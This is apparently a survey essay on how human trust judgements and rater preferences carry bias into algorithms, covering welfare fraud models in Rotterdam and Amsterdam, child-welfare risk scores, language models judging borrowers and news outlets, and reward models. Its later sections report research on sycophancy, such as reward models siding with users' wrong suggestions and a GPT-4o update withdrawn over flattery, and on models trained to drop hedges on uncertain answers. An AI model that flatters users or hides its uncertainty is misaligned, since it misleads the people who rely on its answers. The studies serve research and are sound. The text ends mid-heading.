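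The main data came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the preferred answer. A reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice compared copies of the same answer that differed only in the writer's stated identity. It chose the woman's copy over the man's 90% of the time, and the copy with "I am black." over the one with "I am white." 79% of the time. Tiny differences in score can produce such figures if they consistently favour the same identity. But the identity sentences also changed which of two different answers won. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

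Before preference training, the base models favoured different groups. Flan-T5, for example, strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured the woman's copy. When trained on Anthropic data with machine-written answers, the reward models instead favoured answers with no added sentence, and "white" over "black". The direction of the bias therefore depended more on the preference data than on the base model. This comparison is weakened because the team had to measure the untrained models differently, by asking them in words which answer was better.

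Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about the people who voted, and nobody recorded who they were. Reddit users may upvote comments that draw on personal experience, and a reward model could learn to associate "I am a woman" with such comments even if no voter favoured women. Adding sentences like "I am a woman" at random to the training answers greatly reduced their effect on accuracy, with little loss of overall performance.

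Kumar and colleagues found that base models converged, while Christian and colleagues found a gap that often persisted. The two results are compatible. Preference data probably overrides the base model's leanings where the data contains a strong pattern, and leaves them in place where it contains little relevant information, as on whether love is greater than freedom.

Image generators provide another rough comparison. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, started with pictures of people in various occupations and adjusted them to raise their score from a reward model. The prompts did not mention race. The table shows how many pictures of Black people a classifier labelled as white afterwards:

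| Scorer | Training on human preferences | Black before, white after |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Yes, starting from CLIP | 86.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 80.5% |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | No | 32.8% |
| A measure of fine detail | No training data at all | 10.4% |
| PickScore | Yes, starting from a CLIP-based model | 8.0% |

HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP or a model based on it, but their leanings ended up on opposite sides of CLIP's. Preference data can apparently strengthen or weaken a leaning in the base model. Raising the PickScore also made pictures of women sexual more often, by 19 percentage points, compared with 7 for men. The two datasets differ in their images and prompts as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show that the raters caused the difference. The classifier was also based on CLIP, which makes the CLIP result less certain than the others.

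These are the designs side by side:

| Audit | Held fixed | Varied | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Base models, pool of answers | Raters' group | Raters, apart from chance differences between samples |
| Christian and colleagues | Preference data, training settings | Base model | Base model |
| Kumar and colleagues | Preference data, then base models | Base model, then preference data | Preference data as a whole |
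| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Type of base model, for two scorers | Preference data | Preference data, roughly |
| Li and colleagues | Base model, for one pair of reward models | Preference data and training method | Neither, though the pair hints at the data |
| Elle; Mire and colleagues | Test questions | Everything else | Neither |

Li and colleagues' two reward models started from the same base, but the gap between religions was 14.9 points for one and 9.9 for the other.

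Only Ali and colleagues varied the raters, and the effects they found were small. A study could measure the influence of raters and base model together by training several base models on ratings from several groups, and on ratings from random groups of the same size. Ali and colleagues have most of what such a study would need, since they trained seven base models and know each rater's group.

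## Judging whether people can be trusted

Welfare offices, banks and child protection agencies use software to judge whether people can be trusted. An error can leave someone without an income, which rarely happens when a news story or a chatbot's answer is misjudged. The labels mostly come from officials' past decisions, which may never have been checked against what was in the person's bank account or happening in their home.

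### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something important, whether or not the truster can check up on it. In the model, this trust rests on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills for the task, benevolence means wishing the truster well, and integrity means keeping to principles the truster accepts. A person can have some of these qualities without the others, as when a friend is kind and honest but hopeless with money. Trust also depends on the truster, because some people rely on strangers more readily than others do.

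An official reading a welfare application mostly has to judge the applicant's ability and integrity. A wrong figure on a form may be a lie, or the applicant may have misread the question. If the official records either case only as "fraud", a model trained on those records can't distinguish lies from mistakes.

### How suspicion enters a model

An official's suspicion can enter a model as an input, such as a remark in somebody's file, or as the label that the model learns to predict. A prejudiced remark affects the score of the person it describes, whereas a prejudiced label affects everyone who resembles that person, including applicants the official never met. Training should give remarks little weight if they have nothing to do with outcomes. But when the same official writes the remark and decides the outcome used as the label, even a false remark will predict the label.

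Another problem with fraud records, which researchers call selective labels, is that they contain outcomes only for people whom somebody chose to investigate. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare have broken a rule. An office investigates 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It investigates 500 women after tips from neighbours and finds 300. The records show violations by 20% of the men and 60% of the women investigated, so a model trained on them will treat women as three times as risky.

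Unfair suspicion of a group can also bias a model in that group's favour. If caseworkers refer women for investigation on weaker evidence than men, a larger share of the investigated women than of the investigated men will turn out to have done nothing wrong. A model trained on accurate results from these investigations will then learn to rate women as lower risk.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail when outcomes are known only for the people officials chose to investigate. These corrections typically give more weight to investigated people who resemble those nobody investigated. If officials never investigate a certain kind of applicant, there is nobody similar to give more weight to. The researchers propose adding data based on the decisions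 experts make consistently. That helps if the experts are right when they agree, but it would also preserve a bias they all share. Investigating a random sample avoids the problem, but it burdens people whom nobody suspects.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their risk of fraud. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident.

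The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. A caseworker could record, for instance, that someone's clothing, make-up or hair was unsuitable for a job application. For general comments, the software stored a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if the field was blank. Praise for a person's ambition therefore had the same effect as a complaint about the lack of it. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

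Caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and leaving that field blank slightly raised the score of a typical young migrant. A caseworker's opinion could have a much larger effect. In one test, the journalists added a caseworker's doubt about finding work to the profile of a hypothetical Arabic-speaking migrant, and he moved up 3,290 places on a simulated list of 30,000.

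The journalists isolated the effect of gender by making two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. The average score was nearly 0.02 higher in the all-women copy, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the unaltered data, the gap between women and men was only 0.01, so other differences between them had partly hidden the effect of gender. Similar tests showed that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. Language skill is a proxy for ethnicity here, although the city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

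Being young raised a person's score more than any other factor, but the training data included very few young people. Of the 12,707 people in the data, all of whom the city had investigated, 52 were under 27. A representative sample of that size would have included about 880.

The labels used to train Rotterdam's welfare fraud model were also unrepresentative. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some investigations had begun with a random draw, others with an anonymous tip or a campaign against one group, such as all young men on welfare in a certain neighbourhood. The fraud label also covered honest mistakes. Rotterdam says that many violations occur because people don't understand the rule that they must promptly report small changes in their lives. A model trained on such labels can treat a limited ability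 to deal with Dutch forms as a sign of dishonesty.

The audit is strong evidence that the model treated otherwise identical people differently because of their gender and language. It could not show whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the city withheld the labels. It also could not show whether those groups really broke the rules more often, or whether caseworkers had been prejudiced against them.

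The model was also inaccurate. In the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If a random check finds a violation 21% of the time, checking the people the model selected would find one about 32% of the time, so more than two thirds of them would have done nothing wrong.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides whether to pass an application to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to be justified.

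Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input contributed to a score. They also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded them to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. The city then gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and ran the journalists' fairness tests on its own confidential data.

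Amsterdam trained its welfare AI on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each case was labelled "worth investigating" or not, and the city admitted that staff could interpret this differently. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7%.

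That difference distorts the scores. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, and that each kind of case looks the same in both sets. An application that scores 0.56 then has about a 9% chance of being worth investigating.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. An application that both the model and the caseworkers had let through counted as correctly passed, even if it contained an error that nobody had noticed. The first model produced these results:

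| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

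### Why the fairness measures conflict

By three of these measures, the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harder on Dutch applicants, since a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The percentages become easier to compare as numbers of people, here for 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
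| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, passed | 226 | 393 |

According to the labels, 597 of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, compared with 470 of the Dutch. The conflict comes from this difference. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, t the share of those cases that the model catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are wrong is then

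$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + t\,p}$$

Suppose the city had made the model equally good for both groups, with a false positive rate of 30% and half of the real cases caught. It would wrongly flag 121 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and correctly flag 299, so 29% of its flags would be wrong. It would wrongly flag 159 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants and correctly flag 235, so 40% of its flags would be wrong. The gap between the groups in the share of flags that are wrong would grow from 6 percentage points to nearly 12. The city's own measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, would also differ, at 12.1% for non-Dutch applicants and 15.9% for Dutch applicants.

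Lighthouse Reports says that reducing the gap in false positive rates must, mathematically, enlarge the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, in the overall share of people flagged, or in both. This is slightly too strong. With a false positive rate of 30% for everyone, a model that caught 40% of the non-Dutch cases and 67% of the Dutch ones would be wrong in about 34% of its flags for either group. The gap in the overall share flagged would also shrink, from 18 points to 11. But the model would have to be made deliberately worse at finding non-Dutch cases. When groups differ in p, the share of people who are actual cases, no model that makes wrong flags can have the same false positive rate, the same share of wrong flags and the same share of cases caught for each group.

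All of this depends on the labels being correct. Suppose investigators had wrongly marked 100 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, and the model flagged these people as often as others with the same label. About 59 flags that counted as correct would then be mistakes. The share of flags on non-Dutch applicants that were wrong would rise from 33% to 45%, above the Dutch figure, so the only measure that had favoured non-Dutch applicants would favour Dutch applicants instead. Bias in the labels can therefore change which group a fairness test identifies as disadvantaged.

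### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among cases marked worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

In an invented example, the training data has 1,000 cases from each group, with 600 of the non-Western and 500 of the Western cases marked worth investigating. Weighting each marked non-Western case by 0.92 and each marked Western case by 1.1 gives both groups the equivalent of about 550 marked cases. Weighting the unmarked cases by 1.125 and 0.9 respectively gives each group the equivalent of 450. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from using proxies for nationality.

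In the tests, reweighting removed most of the gap in wrongly flagged applicants between Western and non-Western nationalities. As expected from the arithmetic, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities might still leave a group such as migrant women at a disadvantage. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register nonetheless stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

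A live pilot in 2023 did not confirm this. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and flagged more people than caseworkers had, but it was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. Both of its earlier biases had reversed, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The low threshold probably explains why the model flagged too many applications, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting by nationality may have overcorrected the nationality bias on new applications, but the reweighted model had still wrongly flagged men more often in the earlier tests. The applicants may have changed, or the investigators, who decide whether a flag counts as wrong, may have applied the vague label differently.

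Chance may also have contributed to the result for women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 3.6 points.

The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros, and went back to screening by caseworkers.

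### Why the model did not copy the caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first model, trained on the results of past investigations, wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

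This counts against the idea that a model simply copies the prejudices of the officials who supplied its data. Selective labels offer one explanation. If caseworkers had long referred women and Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, the training data would contain many such people whom investigators had cleared. The model would then have learned to rate these groups as lower risk than men and non-Dutch applicants.

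Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are others. The training cases were investigations of people already on welfare, who may differ from new applicants. The caseworkers also saw more than 15 pieces of information. The investigators may still have been too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, even though the caseworkers who did the first screening were not. The city could have tested this by having several investigators judge the same files with the nationality removed.

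In the pilot, however, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening by then, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person also reviewed each application.

### Caseworkers' impressions in child-welfare scores

Unlike the Amsterdam investigators, who had documents to check, child protection workers must often judge how a family will behave from a few meetings. More than 30 US states have adopted the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which caseworkers score a family's risk factors. Developers have since built these scores into algorithms.

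Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined an existing dataset of 2,000 cases from Washington State that contained caseworkers' scores and a coded version of their written notes. The scores often did not match the notes. When the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers recorded no risk from it in 31.5% of cases. When the notes indicated that a child could protect itself, they still recorded at least a moderate risk on that point in 45% of cases.

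Some of these contradictions may have a reasonable explanation. A caseworker may score past abuse as serious and then note that the other parent has removed the danger, but a model that receives only the scores lacks this information.

The researchers then used the individual scores to predict the overall risk rating, and a parent's "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors. Each additional point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 1.52, which would raise a probability from 30% to 39%. Parents who scored poorly on cooperation also tended to get low scores for parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child, with correlations of 0.5 or more.

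When caseworkers rate a parent's cooperation, they are partly judging their own relationship with the family. A parent may refuse help because the caseworker was disrespectful, and the form then records the refusal as a risk to the child. Saxena and colleagues conclude that caseworkers' perceptions become part of the risk scores. Their analysis supports this, but it can't show how often the perceptions are wrong. The overall rating came from caseworkers too, so the regression mostly shows that one of their impressions predicts another. Uncooperative parents may pose a greater risk, and only evidence of what later happened to the children could settle that. The analysis did not compare families by race or income, so it is not evidence of bias against a social group.

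### Language models as judges of people

A general-purpose language model can assess a person without records of past cases. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models from OpenAI and Google with about 1,000 human participants in each of five scenarios: rating a senior manager, lending to a friend who is starting a business, donating to a friend's charity, joining a guided trip, and leaving a child with a babysitter.

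Each description presented the person as high or low in ability, benevolence and integrity. It also gave their gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which makes 144 combinations. The models judged each combination 12 times, for 43,200 simulations in all. They first commented on the person, then named an amount, such as the size of a loan or a number of hours, and then filled in a questionnaire about the person's three qualities. About 200 people took part in each scenario, and each judged one person.

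Both models and people gave higher ratings to those whom the text described as able, kind or honest, but the descriptions affected the models' ratings more. In the manager scenario, the difference between high and low ability changed the models' ratings by an average of 3.6 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for people. People also tended to form one general impression of a person. In the loan scenario, people's ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. The related scores on the child-welfare form may reflect the same tendency.

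The models showed little demographic bias when judging managers and fairly little when judging babysitters and most trip guides, but more when deciding how much to lend. The table shows how many more dollars each judge would lend, after allowing for the person's other characteristics and the judge's ratings of the three qualities. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Muslim, not Christian | Jewish, not Christian |
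|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5,415 | 23,155 | −6,156 | (3,017) |
| GPT-4o mini | 2,676 | 16,626 | −4,955 | 1,749 |
| o3-mini | 7,302 | 34,683 | (−554) | 13,860 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 1,912 | 10,788 | (−275) | 2,619 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7,684 | 14,517 | (925) | 13,094 |
| People | (−4,270) | (−4,174) | (3,746) | (4,518) |

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people. The claim that they are more systematic is well supported, since all five models lent more to men and to older people. It is less certain that the models' biases are stronger, because the loan scenario had only 201 people and their answers varied widely, making the human estimates very imprecise. In the donation scenario, people gave men $984 less than women, a larger gap than any model showed, but it was not significant either.

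Biases may vary more between people than between a single model's answers, which could explain much of the contrast. Suppose that half of all lenders would give men 5,000 dollars more and the other half would give women 5,000 dollars more. Every lender is biased, but the average gap is zero. Asking one model 1,728 times is more like questioning a single lender repeatedly, so its bias shows up clearly. Since each participant judged only one person, the study could not measure how biased individual people were. An applicant whom one prejudiced lender turns down can try another, but if many banks use the same model, they may all apply the same bias.

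The models may also give too much weight to whatever a prompt mentions. The loan prompt gave no income, assets or business plan, so a model may treat an age of 60 as a sign of savings or experience. Human participants may have ignored age, or avoided using religion because they knew it would look bad. But a general habit of overweighting details would not explain why the models showed so little demographic bias about babysitters. Text about business and money may contain stronger associations with older men than text about childcare does.

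The regression makes the size of these effects harder to interpret. If a model rates older applicants as more able and lends them more for that reason, the regression's estimate of the age effect leaves out that part of their advantage. Comparing average loans across age groups would include it, and this is possible because every combination of characteristics appeared equally often.

An earlier experiment found a gender bias in the other direction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had older models play a game in which one player receives $10 and sends some of it to another. The second player receives triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. Most of the models sent more to women. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual when the other player was a woman and $0.21 less when it was a man.

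The three-part model of trust could explain both results. Trust in the game depends on whether the other player is generous and fair, while a business loan also depends on whether the borrower can run a company. A stereotype of women as kinder and men as better at business would favour women in the game and men for the loan. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models as well as different tasks.

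Neither study traced the biases it found to human raters. Both tested finished models, so the biases may come from the base models instead. Repeating the loan test on one model before and after preference training would show whether that training increased, reduced or did not change the advantage given to men and older people.

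## Judging whether sources and answers can be trusted

A chatbot that searches the web relies on some sites more than others, and its users must decide whether to believe its answer. Few people can check every claim, so they go by signs such as a publisher's reputation, an author's name or a confident tone. A model can learn to go by the same signs from raters' choices, but also from the text it was trained on before raters were involved.

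### How models rate news outlets

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, later updated) gave nine language models from 2024 the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. They compared the results with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with the experts' ranking.

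The models were given only a web address, so they were rating reputations rather than articles. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

To look for a political lean, the researchers subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating for 2,683 US sites. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more generously than right-leaning ones. Instructing the models to identify as Republican was enough to make all nine favour right-leaning sites.

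Subtracting the expert ratings from a model's ratings can make the model look politically biased when it isn't. Suppose a model has no political lean but gives more extreme ratings than the experts, such as 0.9 where they give 0.8 and 0.3 where they give 0.4. Left-leaning sites in this dataset have higher expert ratings on average, so the model would appear to favour the left.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by comparing sites that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had put in the same category. Six models read the homepages of 2,286 sites. Among the sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This suggests that the models have a real political lean, although the right-leaning sites may have been closer to NewsGuard's borderline. The lean may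 also affect what users read, since Dai, Cao and colleagues, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that language models tend to cite left-leaning sources more.

### Experts are raters too

All these audits measure models against expert ratings, which are also human trust assessments. NewsGuard's reviewers, for example, judge sites by criteria that people chose, such as whether a site discloses its owners and how it corrects mistakes. The six sets of ratings in Yang and Menczer's list agree closely, which shows that the experts apply similar standards but not that the standards are right.

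Other people apply different criteria. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian volunteers rate six news sites each, and their ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Nearly all the volunteers put factual accuracy first, as the models did, but they rarely cared who owned a site and gave more weight to its language and writing style.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three open models with both experts and the public. They used 27 US and 20 German outlets, expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and surveys that reported each political camp's answers separately. These are the correlations for the credibility of US outlets:

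| Ratings by | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The researchers suggest that models seem to lean left because they follow the experts, whose ratings are much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the table well. Independents were closest to the experts, so models that followed the experts should also resemble Independents. If Mixtral and the Independents correlate with the experts at 0.84 and 0.77, they must correlate with each other by at least 0.30, but their correlation in the table is 0.08.

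The likely reason is that the table mixes two sets of model ratings. The team asked the models to rate factual reporting on the experts' scale and trustworthiness on the survey's scale, and the two sets of ratings apparently differed a lot. The figures for the camps are also uncertain. With 27 outlets, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass the paper's significance threshold. None of the nine correlations between a model and a camp reaches that level, although the paper marks several as significant.

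In Germany, the main divide was between people who agree with the mainstream media and people who reject them. The experts' credibility ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the first group's ratings and −0.08 with the second group's. All three models' ratings correlated closely with the experts', at 0.86 to 0.93.

Even a clear match with Democrats would not show that Democratic raters had caused it. The models' training data may have included the expert ratings, since GPT-oss named one of the rating sites in 1.8% of its explanations. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise what their training text says about each outlet, which would explain why models from three companies agree so well. Loru and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Google's Gemini had an F1 score of 0.78 when given only the address, nearly as high as its 0.86 when given the whole homepage. If the models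 had learned which outlets to trust from ordinary raters, they would probably also agree less with the experts, given how the Italian volunteers did.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) cites more direct evidence that a political lean can arise without raters' preferences. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, reward models favoured left-leaning content even when they were trained on verified true statements instead of human preferences. As with the loan test, comparing a model before and after preference training would show how much raters add to the lean.

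### What a named author changes

A news site's name is relevant to whether the site can be trusted, but it should matter much less to whether one agrees with a statement. Germani and Spitale tested whether naming a source changes language models' agreement, using 4,800 short texts on 24 political, social and health topics. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rated their agreement with each text from 0 to 100%, once without a source and nine times with different sources, such as "a person from France" or another language model.

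When the prompt named no source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the text to "a person from China". The drop was largest for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international relations. On international relations, agreement also fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 5 for Mistral and 3 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

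The models' explanations suggest that this was not simple hostility, because they seem to have switched from judging whether the text was right to judging whether such a person would say it. Deepseek Reasoner gave a text in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a plea for universal public healthcare 95%, but 0% when the author was American, because the plea did not match the US system.

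Germani and Spitale think this bias comes from associations in the training text. They say preference training could also be a cause if it rewards models for repeating official positions on sensitive topics. They did not test either idea, but a developer who uses a model to grade essays or moderate posts can still avoid much of the bias by leaving out the author's nationality.

### Wrong grades from an AI or a colleague

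People also react to labels showing where something came from, including the label "AI". Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work already graded 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 for some teachers and a 2 for others. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system.

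The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the correct one, on average:

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh mistake when they believed an AI had made it. The estimated increase in the uncorrected part was 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, and 0.20 points (14%) without adjustment. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient mistakes. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 0.30 points, but a joint analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

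The label mattered less than the wrong grade. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague and the correct answers were marked on the page, teachers' grades were still off by an average of 1.38 points, almost half of the original three-point error.

Goulas and colleagues explain the effect of the AI label mainly by perceived ability, arguing that teachers let a harsh grade stand because they think the AI is competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller in the harsh case. The teachers also answered these questions after grading, so their answers may partly be justifications for the grading decisions they had just made.

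The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so it is unclear whether the groups differ. If a school trained its next grading program on grades that teachers had reviewed in this way, the training labels would retain some of the old program's harshness.

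### Why confident answers win

Raters who compare two chatbot answers usually have no list of correct answers to check them against, so they may favor the one that sounds more confident. Confidence is a reasonable sign of knowledge in daily life, where people who know something tend to sound surer than people who are guessing. But a reward model that learns this preference will also reward a confident tone in wrong answers.

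Suppose that, before preference training, a model gives 500 answers without hedging, of which 90% are right, and another 500 hedged with "I think", of which 50% are right. Users can then use the hedges to judge which answers are more reliable. If training removes the hedges and changes nothing else, the model's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a user who has learned to rely on its unhedged answers will now be misled by 30% of them instead of 10%.

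*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews work from 2024 which found that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. The order matters more than the sign, and it suggests that raters dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. The review also describes an earlier, contrary finding that after RLHF, the confidence models stated in numbers matched their accuracy better than before, even though their internal probabilities matched it less well.

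Newer reward models still penalize expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one ranked first on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer stated flatly higher than a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

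### Why agreeable answers win

A rater who shares a user's mistaken belief will think an answer that corrects it is wrong. A rater with no view may still find the correction rude. Either way, the rater's choice between answers rewards sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, they also found that people in existing preference data more often chose answers that matched the user's views.

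The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over sycophancy and published an account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Shapira and colleagues list OpenAI among those who suggest that preference signals favouring agreeable answers may strengthen sycophancy. They add that such evidence is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

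Fein and colleagues measured the reward side separately. They kept only questions on which a reward model picked the right answer unaided, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
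| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The three Skywork models had the same training process but started from different base models. Their rates of agreeing with a wrong suggestion range from 24% to 43%, so the preference data can't be the only influence.

The team also tried to remove both leanings by finding the direction that corresponds to each one in a reward model's internal representation and subtracting it. This reduced the penalty for hedging but did not work for agreement, because the models then also agreed less with users who were right, or got worse in other ways.

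Agreeing with a user is often correct, which makes raters' taste for it hard to measure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
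| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and argue that this counts against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. But preference training can amplify a weak preference, so that a model trained on raters who favour one kind of answer 55% of the time gives that kind 88% of the time. Their better argument is that the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. They acknowledge that a model may still learn simply that agreement is rewarded, but they did not train any models on these datasets to find out.

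Fourteen finished models answered about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement. When the models had no information about the user, they agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of answers, depending on the model. So current training methods do not inevitably produce sycophancy. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. This increase came from the prompt, so replacing the raters might not prevent it.

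### A shared leaning or a group difference

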